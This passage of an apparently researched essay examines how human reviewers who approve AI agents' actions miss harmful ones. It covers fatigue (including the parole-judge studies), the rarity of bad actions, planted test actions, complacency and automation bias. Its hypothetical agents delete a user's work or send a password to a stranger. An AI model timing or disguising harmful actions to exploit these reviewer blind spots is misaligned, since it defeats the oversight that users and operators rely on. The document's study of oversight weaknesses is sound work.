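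As the task went on, participants answered faster and became less confident, but their accuracy rose slightly, with a correlation of 0.31 between a review's position and how accurately people judged it. The improvement levelled off around the 35th review. Meng and colleagues suggest that people developed rough rules of thumb while also becoming more uncertain. Someone who had recorded only speed and confidence might well have concluded that participants were tiring and had started to rush.

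The experiment can't rule out fatigue, however. Participants were right only 50.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They flagged 35.8% of the fake reviews and 34.2% of the real ones, a d′ of about 0.04. Accuracy this close to chance has little room to fall, so even severe fatigue would barely have lowered it. A study of fatigue needs a task that rested reviewers do well, though not perfectly.

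People who trained beforehand may still learn during the session, so a comparison with late starters gives only the net effect of fatigue and extra practice. If the two groups do equally well, there may have been no fatigue, or learning may have hidden it.

### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for fatigue in real decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks split the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to close to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

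The step from this pattern to tired judges relies on several premises:

- Prisoners who appear late in a session have cases as strong as those who appear early.
- Judges decide when to take a break without regard to what kind of case comes next.
- Ruling against the prisoner is the easier choice, because it leaves things as they are.
- Deciding case after case wears judges down, and a break restores them.

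Danziger and colleagues had evidence for most of these premises. They reported that the order of cases depended almost entirely on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and that the lawyers couldn't see how earlier cases had gone. The seriousness of the crime and the other recorded facts didn't explain the pattern. Judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2), which fits the idea that they take more effort. The last premise is more speculative, since a meal break also provides food and perhaps improves mood.

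Weinshall-Margel and Shapard challenged the first premise in a reply published the same year. After talking to people involved in the hearings, including a judge, they argued that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. But Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say whether the decline was still as large.

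Glöckner's own objection concerns when judges stop. He simulated a judge who never tires, hears cases in random order, has about an hour per session, and avoids starting a case that would run past the limit. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left there is time for only 12% of the cases that will end favourably, compared with 46% of those that will end unfavourably. Since 36% of all cases end favourably, only about 13% of the cases that still fit will do so. A case postponed because it is too long moves to the start of the next session and raises the favourable rate there. Within a simulated session, the favourable rate fell from about 45% to near zero, although the judge decided cases the same way throughout.

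This requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Without that foresight, the simplest form of the artefact disappeared. A drop of roughly 15 points reappeared when Glöckner allowed successive rulings to be slightly correlated and discarded the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. He acknowledges that session timing can't explain everything, particularly why the day's first cases did so well.

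The effect is also suspiciously large. Glöckner converts the original drop to a standardised difference of 1.96, and contrasts it with the 0.04 found when 23 laboratories tried to replicate the idea that exerting self-control depletes it. Nautilus' *Impossibly hungry judges* goes further and argues that readers should dismiss the original finding because no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large. That seems too strong, because although an implausibly large effect is a good reason to look for other causes, tiredness could still explain a smaller part of the drop.

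Newer data suggest that parole rates do fall during a session. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 more rulings from the same setting and kept the cases at the end of each session. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to around 30%. The decline remained when they compared prisoners with the same legal representation, and they found little sign that judges aiming for a certain session length were the main cause. Two of the four authors also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. Accounts of how the cases were ordered also conflict. The 2011 paper attributes the order to when the lawyers arrived, while officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random.

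The position of a case probably affects parole decisions in this court, though by much less than the original figures suggest. It is unclear whether fatigue is the reason, and Meier and colleagues list hunger and mood as other possible causes. They also mention a study of asylum judges that found the reverse pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed. Even a perfectly randomised version of the parole study would not show that the judges' decisions got worse, because there is no answer key for who deserved parole. The grant rate may fall only because the threshold (c) changed.

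Studies of AI agents can easily reproduce the timing problem. Suppose reviewers work for a fixed hour and rejecting an action takes longer than approving it. Only fast reviewers will reach the 400th request, and many of them will approve nearly everything. The rejection rate will then seem to fall over the sequence even if no reviewer changes. Giving everyone the same number of requests avoids this, as long as the researchers also report who dropped out.

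### From clock hands to commands

Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice the double jump. A command in an approval request stays on the screen until the reviewer answers, which may be the most important difference between the two tasks. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence available by the early 1970s in *Decision and Stress* and concluded that detection doesn't decline over time when signals remain in view. The vigilance findings therefore probably apply better to someone watching an agent work live than to someone answering its requests. A tired reviewer can still miss a bad command, most likely by reading it carelessly or not at all.

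The pace is different too. In an experiment from the late 1970s, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman had people listen for faint tones or small changes in loudness. Their sensitivity fell only when sounds came every two seconds and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Someone reviewing a command also relies on memory, to compare it with what the user asked for, but usually works much more slowly, taking several seconds per decision in Yan's study.

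There is little evidence on slow tasks that involve reading. The 1995 meta-analysis of vigilance studies covered 138 experimental conditions and found an average standardised loss of sensitivity of 0.71. Only 39 of those conditions used symbols such as letters or digits, and only four of the 39 had a slow pace. The symbol tasks also differed greatly from reading code. In one study, participants watched for a zero in a series of blurry digits.

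Reading code might also be more tiring than watching a clock, since it takes more thought. The approval experiments described so far are mostly too short to show whether it is. Even the participants in Yan's study who ruled on every action spent less than two and a half minutes deciding.

An experiment with a simulated autopilot comes closer to the length of a real shift. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance during a supervisory task* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people approved or rejected an autopilot's decisions for about 90 minutes. The display showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position. When one of these changed markedly, participants had to say whether it had moved in the same direction as the previous change, which was the rule for a correct decision. They judged 152 decisions, spaced 8 to 92 seconds apart.

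Participants blinked more often and for longer as the session went on, which suggests that they were getting tired or less alert. But their accuracy stayed at about 90%, with no credible change across ten blocks. The published estimates are consistent with a fall of three or four percentage points over the session, but make a much larger one unlikely. Responses were slower after a long wait between decisions, so idle time affected speed more clearly than time on task did.

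This is mildly reassuring, but the study had few participants and gave all of them a break halfway through, which may have restored their attention. Ficarella and colleagues also left out the roughly 10% of trials in which participants gave no answer. If participants failed to answer more often as they tired, accuracy on the remaining trials could have stayed high even though they were missing more. A reviewer can't skip a decision when an agent is waiting for permission, so one whose attention has drifted may just click "allow".

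## Missing bad actions because they are rare

A reviewer who is rested, unhurried and willing to check can still miss bad actions because few of the agent's actions are bad. People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial images of baggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

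Errors can also be rare in AI output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A better system would make even fewer errors, which might make them easier to miss.

### Telling rarity from fatigue

Fleck and Mitroff's own 2007 experiment helps separate the two. Participants looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Tools appeared in 50% of the displays in one block, 10% in another and 2% in the longest. Half the participants did the blocks in that order and half in reverse. The ten people who couldn't change their answers missed 10% of the tools in the 50% block, 19% in the 10% block and 31% in the 2% block.

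If fatigue had caused the extra misses, people should have done worse on the 2% block when it came last, but Fleck and Mitroff found no systematic effect of order. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect of fatigue, but a modest effect can't easily account for a tripling.

Participants could also look at each display for as long as they liked, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that experts who screen medical images can do the same. Research on rare targets is therefore probably a better guide to approval requests than Mackworth's clock.

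Within a single session, though, the prevalence effect can look like fatigue. CREST's *detecting rare targets*, a guide from a security research centre, explains that people slowly build up an expectation of how likely a target is, through experience. Suppose a reviewer starts by expecting one bad action in ten but meets one in a hundred. Over the first few hundred requests, they may become less suspicious and catch fewer bad actions, even if they aren't tired.

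Researchers can reduce this problem by making bad actions as rare in the practice session as in the scored part of the study. They can also compare two remedies, a rest and a short run of frequent bad actions. The rest should help a tired reviewer but do little to change how often they expect bad actions, while the run should change that expectation without giving them a rest.

### Why people miss rare targets

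The best-supported explanation is that people who seldom see a target need more evidence before they report one. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, false alarms fell from 0.70% in the block where 50% of trials had a target to 0.06% in the block where 2% did. Combined with the average miss rates, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 in both blocks, while the threshold for reporting a target (c) rises from 0.59 to 1.37. This calculation is fragile because it depends on only about seven false alarms in one block and six in the other.

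*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found the same pattern across many more experiments. Each comparison was between a prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), and sensitivity did not differ reliably. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they lacked the data.

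When reviewers raise their threshold for flagging an action, they let more bad actions through. A study that tracks only the catch rate would show a decline, even though a higher threshold alone is not degradation as defined here.

People's beliefs about prevalence can move the threshold even when the real rate stays the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers falsely told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays they had correctly cleared. They then found more real targets and raised more false alarms.

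A second explanation is that people stop looking sooner. Peltier and Becker asked 141 students to find a letter T among Ls. When the T appeared in 10% of trials instead of 50%, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40%, and the average time before a correct "absent" answer fell from 6.5 to 4.9 seconds. The eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) show that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and are less likely to recognise a target they look straight at. For approvals, the equivalent of stopping early would be reading the first half of a long command and clicking "allow" before reaching the harmful part.

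Haste can't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes the abstract of a 2010 experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as expected if people lowered their threshold for answering "present", but they did not speed up these very frequent answers.

The third explanation is that after hundreds of "absent" responses, a person may press the same key again just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff gave ten other participants a key to reverse their previous answer. This group's final miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, with no significant effect of prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but answered too quickly.

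Peltier and Becker report that later studies, including one of their own, did not replicate this result, so a correction key probably doesn't eliminate the effect in general. Letting reviewers take back an approval within a few seconds could still help researchers measure how many misses were slips of the hand, because they could score the first and final answers separately.

### Feedback and expectations

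Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect is stronger when people are told after every display whether they were right. The shift in threshold was nearly one standard deviation larger than without feedback. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Summaries at the end of each block had no reliable effect, though that estimate came from a single publication.

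People who approve an agent's actions seldom get a verdict on each decision. A study that provides one would probably exaggerate the prevalence effect.

Without feedback, people sometimes shift in the opposite direction. As clear examples of a category become scarce, they start to include milder ones, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. For example, if the worst thing an agent does is leave a stray file behind, its reviewer might start rejecting stray files. Caruso and colleagues report that this happens in tasks where people classify items one at a time, much as reviewers do with approval requests. In more realistic searches, withholding feedback has mostly removed the rise in threshold without reversing it. Rarity therefore may not make reviewers more lenient, so researchers should plan a test that can detect a change in either direction.

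Instructions about prevalence matter as well. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students got no feedback after practice, but the experimenters told them before each block what share of the cells would be cancerous. At 10% prevalence, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, an expectation people form from experience can affect their search differently from one they get from instructions. If reviewers at work don't know how often the agent goes wrong, telling participants the rate would change the task.

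### Planted targets change what people find

Seeding bad actions is a problem here, because planted targets can make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 probe trials mixed in with these displays. The probes always contained a T, and the experimenters pointed it out after each answer. The probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and the students who saw them found more of the targets in the ordinary displays.

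In the second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. When every probe contained the same letter, people found more of that letter in ordinary displays but no more of the other. In the fourth experiment, 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% contained the other. The hit rate for the common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and it rose even among participants who got no feedback on the probes. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common, although feedback may help with the rarer letter.

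If these results carry over, seeding only bad actions that delete files may make reviewers better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting leaked data. The canaries that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for checking on reviewers would also change how those reviewers work.

Epping and colleagues found a similar effect in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images, but varied whether they made up 20% or 50% of the separate images on which people got feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when the feedback images were 50% cancerous.

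It is less clear whether planted targets improve sensitivity or only lower the threshold. Becker and colleagues suspect that sensitivity improved, but false alarms in their experiments were too rare to calculate d′. Chen and Howe (2016) had more false alarms to analyse in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, and their result was less favourable.

Chen and Howe ran an experiment that imitated breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. They compared this double screening with a system in which one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. These catch trials raised the share of images with a target that each observer saw from 4% to 44%. The observers were volunteers without medical training, and the researchers told them about the catch trials.

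Observers found more targets with catch trials than under double screening when the targets were blurry discs that resembled tumours. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed roughly the same. A version with letters gave only weak evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe therefore could not recommend a clinical trial. With seven pairs of observers in each experiment, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result fits the idea that frequent targets mainly make people more willing to report a target.

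Chen and Howe's discs are probably more like approval requests than Becker's letters are, because a harmful command can closely resemble a harmless one, whereas a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it.

### How many bad actions a study needs

If researchers plant only a few bad actions in a study, reviewers behave realistically but there is almost nothing to measure. Planting enough to collect plenty of data makes reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work.

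The usual formula for the number of bad actions needed to estimate a catch rate is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

where p is the expected catch rate, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or about 323. A catch rate of 30% needs the same number. That is close to the performance of physicians in a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), who caught between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

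The number of decisions depends on how rare the bad actions are. The last column assumes eight seconds per decision, roughly the pace of Yan's participants.

| Share of actions that are bad | Decisions needed to include 323 bad actions | Total reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 646 | 1.4 hours |
| 10% | 3,230 | 7 hours |
| 1% | 32,300 | 72 hours |
| 0.1% | 323,000 | 718 hours |

These figures treat every decision as independent, which is only reasonable if each reviewer sees one bad action. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so a second decision from one reviewer adds less information than a decision from a new reviewer. The standard correction multiplies the required number of bad actions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of bad actions each reviewer sees and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's results. With ten bad actions per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the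 study needs about 614 bad actions. At 1% prevalence, that requires 62 reviewers, each making 1,000 decisions in a little over two hours.

Measuring a decline takes more data than measuring a single catch rate. Researchers need about 356 bad actions in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%. At 1% prevalence, that comes to more than 71,000 decisions across both groups, before any correction for repeated measurements. Testing the same people early and late can reduce the total, but only to the extent that their early results predict their later ones.

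### Ways to study rare bad actions

Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to streams in which 50%, 20% or 5% of actions are bad, then extrapolate to a real prevalence of, say, 1%. This assumes that they know how performance changes with prevalence, and the evidence on that is mixed. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold was roughly linear, but their analysis included no prevalence below 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from the phone game Airport Scanner and found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players detected it.

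The choice of curve can greatly change the predicted catch rate at low prevalence. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of bad actions at 50% prevalence and 70% at 10%. A straight line through those catch rates predicts 68% at both 1% and 0.1% prevalence, while a logarithmic curve predicts 56% at 1% and 41% at 0.1%. Testing a third prevalence level, as low as the budget allows, would help show which curve fits better.

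The game also shows that overall prevalence may be the wrong quantity to extrapolate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and players had less practice with them. Still, a reviewer who is used to rejecting careless deletions might miss the one request in 10,000 that sends a password to a stranger.

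Accuracy on common targets is a safer basis for ranking people on rare targets than for predicting their catch rates. Peltier and Becker suggest using it as a stand-in for accuracy on rare targets, because testing someone at a realistic prevalence of 0.3% would take several thousand trials. In their experiment, accuracy at 50% prevalence correlated with accuracy at 10% prevalence (r = 0.67). This correlation leaves more than half of the variation between people unexplained, and it can't be used to predict how far everyone's hit rate will fall.

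A study can also pool data from many reviewers. It could reach its 323 bad actions with 323 people who each judge 100 actions, one of them bad, in about 13 minutes. Anthropic took this approach in a study of 1,053 testers, with one dangerous command each. The overall rejection rate was 13.6%, with a margin of error of only about two points.

Pooling results across reviewers who each see one bad action suits only studies of the average reviewer, because one bad action gives almost no information about any individual. It also requires that reviewers develop the expectations they would have at work within a short session, which seems doubtful if those expectations form slowly. To study a decline, researchers would also have to randomise when each person's bad action appears.

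The bad actions also need to vary. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but miss some hard-to-see targets consistently. If all 323 reviewers judged the same subtle command, the study would precisely measure how often they miss that command, but the rate would be a poor guide to how often they miss others.

Letting reviewers vote is different from pooling data, and it can make them miss more bad actions. Epping and colleagues found that, at 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than individuals did on average. If three people each have a 40% chance of catching a bad action, the chance that at least two catch it is 35%. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't use a majority vote among participants to decide which actions were bad.

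A third approach is to add near-miss lures, which are acceptable actions that look much like bad ones. Researchers could keep bad actions at 1% of the stream and make another 10% lures. The lures would produce enough false alarms to show whether reviewers are becoming more willing to approve suspicious-looking requests. But bad actions would still be rare, so the estimate of the catch rate would be no more precise. This method also assumes that a reviewer's threshold for flagging lures changes along with their threshold for flagging bad actions.

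Lures may also affect how closely people look. Godwin (2009), in a thesis on airport screening, suggests making "dummy" items more common to improve screeners' performance. The effect probably depends on how similar the dummy items are to the target. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment in which frequent decoys helped people find a rare target of the same kind, such as one tool among other tools. A water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%. People had to report those decoys, so lures that reviewers should approve may work differently. Reviewers might become stricter if they mistake the lures for bad actions and conclude that the agent is unreliable, or more lenient if they learn that the lures are harmless.

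The right seeding rate therefore depends on the study's question. A study of whether two hours of reviewing weakens judgement can reasonably make 10% or 20% of the actions bad, as long as the rate stays the same throughout. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of bad actions than they would in real work, but the change over time could still be informative. This assumes that tiredness harms judgement about as much when bad actions are common as when they are rare. A smaller group of reviewers who see bad actions only 1% or 2% of the time could provide a rough check of that assumption, though it would detect only a large difference.

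## Complacency and automation bias

When an agent rarely takes bad actions, its reviewer tends to become slower to reject one. The agent's good record also gives the reviewer a reason to check less. Checking less is complacency only when the agent's error rate and the stakes warrant more checking.

Automation bias is a related problem in which people follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

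Suppose a coding tool puts a red label on commands it classifies as risky. A reviewer who approves a harmful command because it has no label makes an error of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a command to delete a folder because the agent described the folder as temporary, even though the file list on the screen shows that it contains the user's own work.

Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate topics. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of both and proposed a single model based on attention. People with several tasks tend to focus on the manual ones and neglect the automated one. They are then likely to miss both problems the machine failed to detect and evidence that its advice is wrong. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice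 did not eliminate it.

### Automation whose reliability never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

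In one experiment, participants monitored an automated routine that detected malfunctions. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those in the variable group. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people who monitored by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions.

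The rarity of failures can't easily explain this result, because the changing automation's average reliability lay between the two constant levels. More likely, constant performance let people settle on an opinion of the automation and stop testing it, while changing performance kept them from settling on one.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is evidence against simple tiredness as the explanation for missed failures. It also matters for the design of approval studies, because programmers usually answer an agent's requests while doing something else. If participants only answer requests, a study may find no complacency even if it is common in programmers' everyday work.

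### Comparing people with and without an aid

An experiment needs a control group with no machine to test whether people miss more when a machine helps them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included one, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could make mistakes but said that the map and gauges were always right.

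The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

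Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between students with and without the aid should "set off alarm bells" about automated cockpits. But if every event counts equally, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses across the 100 events compared with 83.7. They had about 11 more correct responses on the events that the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong.

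Participants might have done even better by using the aid and checking it. The attention they saved did not significantly improve their steering, so a few more glances at the gauges might not have hurt it much. They also knew that the aid was fallible. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so unquestioning trust in it can't explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

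In a follow-up experiment, Skitka gave all 144 students the aid and found that neither telling them that they must verify its instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each one significantly reduced errors. Adding a second crew member did not help either, though that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. A notice on an approval screen that asks people to review carefully may therefore achieve very little.

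### When checking less is reasonable

Skitka's students missed more with the aid but scored higher overall, so it is hard to call their reliance simply careless. The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki made a more general objection in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their view that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the real fault may lie in the system's design. The argument can be broken into five steps:

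1. A person with several tasks can't watch all of them all the time, so checking one means neglecting another.
2. There is therefore a best rate of checking, which depends on how often the system fails, how much a failure costs, and what else the person has to do.
3. Someone who checks at the best rate will still miss some failures, because some happen between checks.
4. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that the person checked too little.
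5. To show complacency, researchers must state the best rate and show that the person checked less often than that.

In the 1993 experiment, detection suffered only when other tasks competed for attention, which supports the starting point. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) raise a similar concern about inferring complacency from missed failures in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. If researchers infer complacency only from errors, they partly define it by the result it is supposed to explain.

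The hardest requirement to meet is defining the best rate at which to check the system. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, notes that it is very difficult to define rigorously how often a supervisor should look at a system. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one attempt, a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

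When the modellers applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would predict. This conclusion depends on the costs the modellers chose. Still, it shows that monitoring can be poor without getting worse, so a study of degradation needs evidence of decline over time.

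The objection shows only that a missed failure can't settle whether people check at the best rate. It also affects the choice of remedy. Alberdi and colleagues, who studied computer aids in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to favour training or new procedures even when these don't address every cause.

### Working out how much checking is enough

The best rate is easier to calculate for approval requests than for a cockpit, because the reviewer can decide separately whether to check each one. A check is worth making when

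p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the action is bad, s is the chance that a check would catch it, L is the loss if a bad action goes ahead, and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, so each check costs $0.50. If a check catches 80% of bad actions and an average bad action costs $200 to fix, checking pays for itself when the proportion of actions that are bad is above 0.50 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 0.31%, about one in 320.

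| Share of actions that are bad | Loss from a bad action | Expected saving per check | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $1.60 | Yes |
| 0.1% | $200 | $0.16 | No |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1.60 | Yes |

A reviewer who approves every action unread will miss every bad one. If one action in 1,000 is bad, this behaviour is complacent when each bad action costs $2,000, but not when it costs $200.

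Reviewers can do better by checking selectively. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is bad, each bad action that gets through loses $200, and a check catches 80% of bad actions. Suppose also that 10% of requests look risky at a glance and contain 80% of the bad actions. A check saves $1.28 on average among the risky-looking requests, where 0.8% of actions are bad, and about four cents among the rest. If a check costs more than four cents but less than $1.28, the best policy is to check only the risky-looking requests, which catches 64% of all bad actions. Researchers who count any catch rate below 100% as a failure would penalize a reviewer for following this policy.

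The formula leaves out the consequences of false alarms, and it assumes that the reviewer knows p. In practice, people learn an agent's error rate partly by checking its work. A reviewer who stops checking may not notice when an update makes the agent worse, so occasional checks are worth making even when the formula implies that checking isn't worthwhile.

Who bears the loss also matters, because a participant on a flat fee loses nothing by approving a harmful command in a simulation. One programmer in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks felt low-stakes, so there was no need to put in as much effort. Researchers can address this by deducting a fixed amount from a bonus for each bad action approved. They can then calculate the participants' own break-even point and compare it with how often participants check.

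### Do early impressions make people check less?

If a good record makes reviewers complacent, people who first see an AI system do well should check it less afterwards. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it. They could accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

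According to the 2026 journal version of *Bias in the Loop*, this early record had no meaningful effect on performance. The sample was large enough that a big effect of this manipulation is unlikely. Three wrong figures also give people practice at finding errors, which should have helped that group further. But three examples are a very short record, and participants could compare every figure with the table in front of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people review an agent they have watched work correctly for months.

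Beck and colleagues also required some participants to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error. The extra effort led these participants to make fewer corrections and accept more of the AI system's wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, although a larger one might have.

The effect of effort could have two explanations: participants may have checked less, or they may have seen the error and let it pass to avoid typing. Approval requests can create the same imbalance, since approving takes one click while rejecting often means explaining to the agent what to do instead. A study should make approving and rejecting equally easy, or researchers may mistake reluctance to type for trust in the agent.

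People's attitude to AI, which the researchers had surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance best. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Nobody can randomly assign attitudes, so the sceptics may have done better because they are more careful in general.

### Following an AI system despite the evidence

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made checking almost effortless. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, so the proposal was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that the proposed grade came from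 a colleague and told the rest that it came from an AI system.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI system had. When the proposed grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. The headline figure of a 22% larger gap comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

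A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been three points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh grade were off by almost half that much, so most of the error came from deferring to a suggested grade, regardless of its source. Without the colleague condition, the researchers might have attributed all of the error to AI. Studies of agents could make a similar comparison by telling some reviewers that a human assistant proposed the action.

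In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. Teachers who rated the AI grader as more able and responsible did leave more of the harsh grade in place. But on average, teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one in both conditions, which is some evidence against the idea that they deferred to it out of greater respect. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

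The experiment is good evidence of automation bias, because the answer was in plain view. It can't show a decline, since each teacher judged only one piece of work.

### Checking that looks careful

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues more closely resembles the real work of reviewing an agent's output, and its results complicate the idea that people miss errors because they don't check. The 36 programmers resolved far more silent defects in the second round than in the first. They knew that the automatic tests covered only basic functions, and in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did at least one check beyond those tests.

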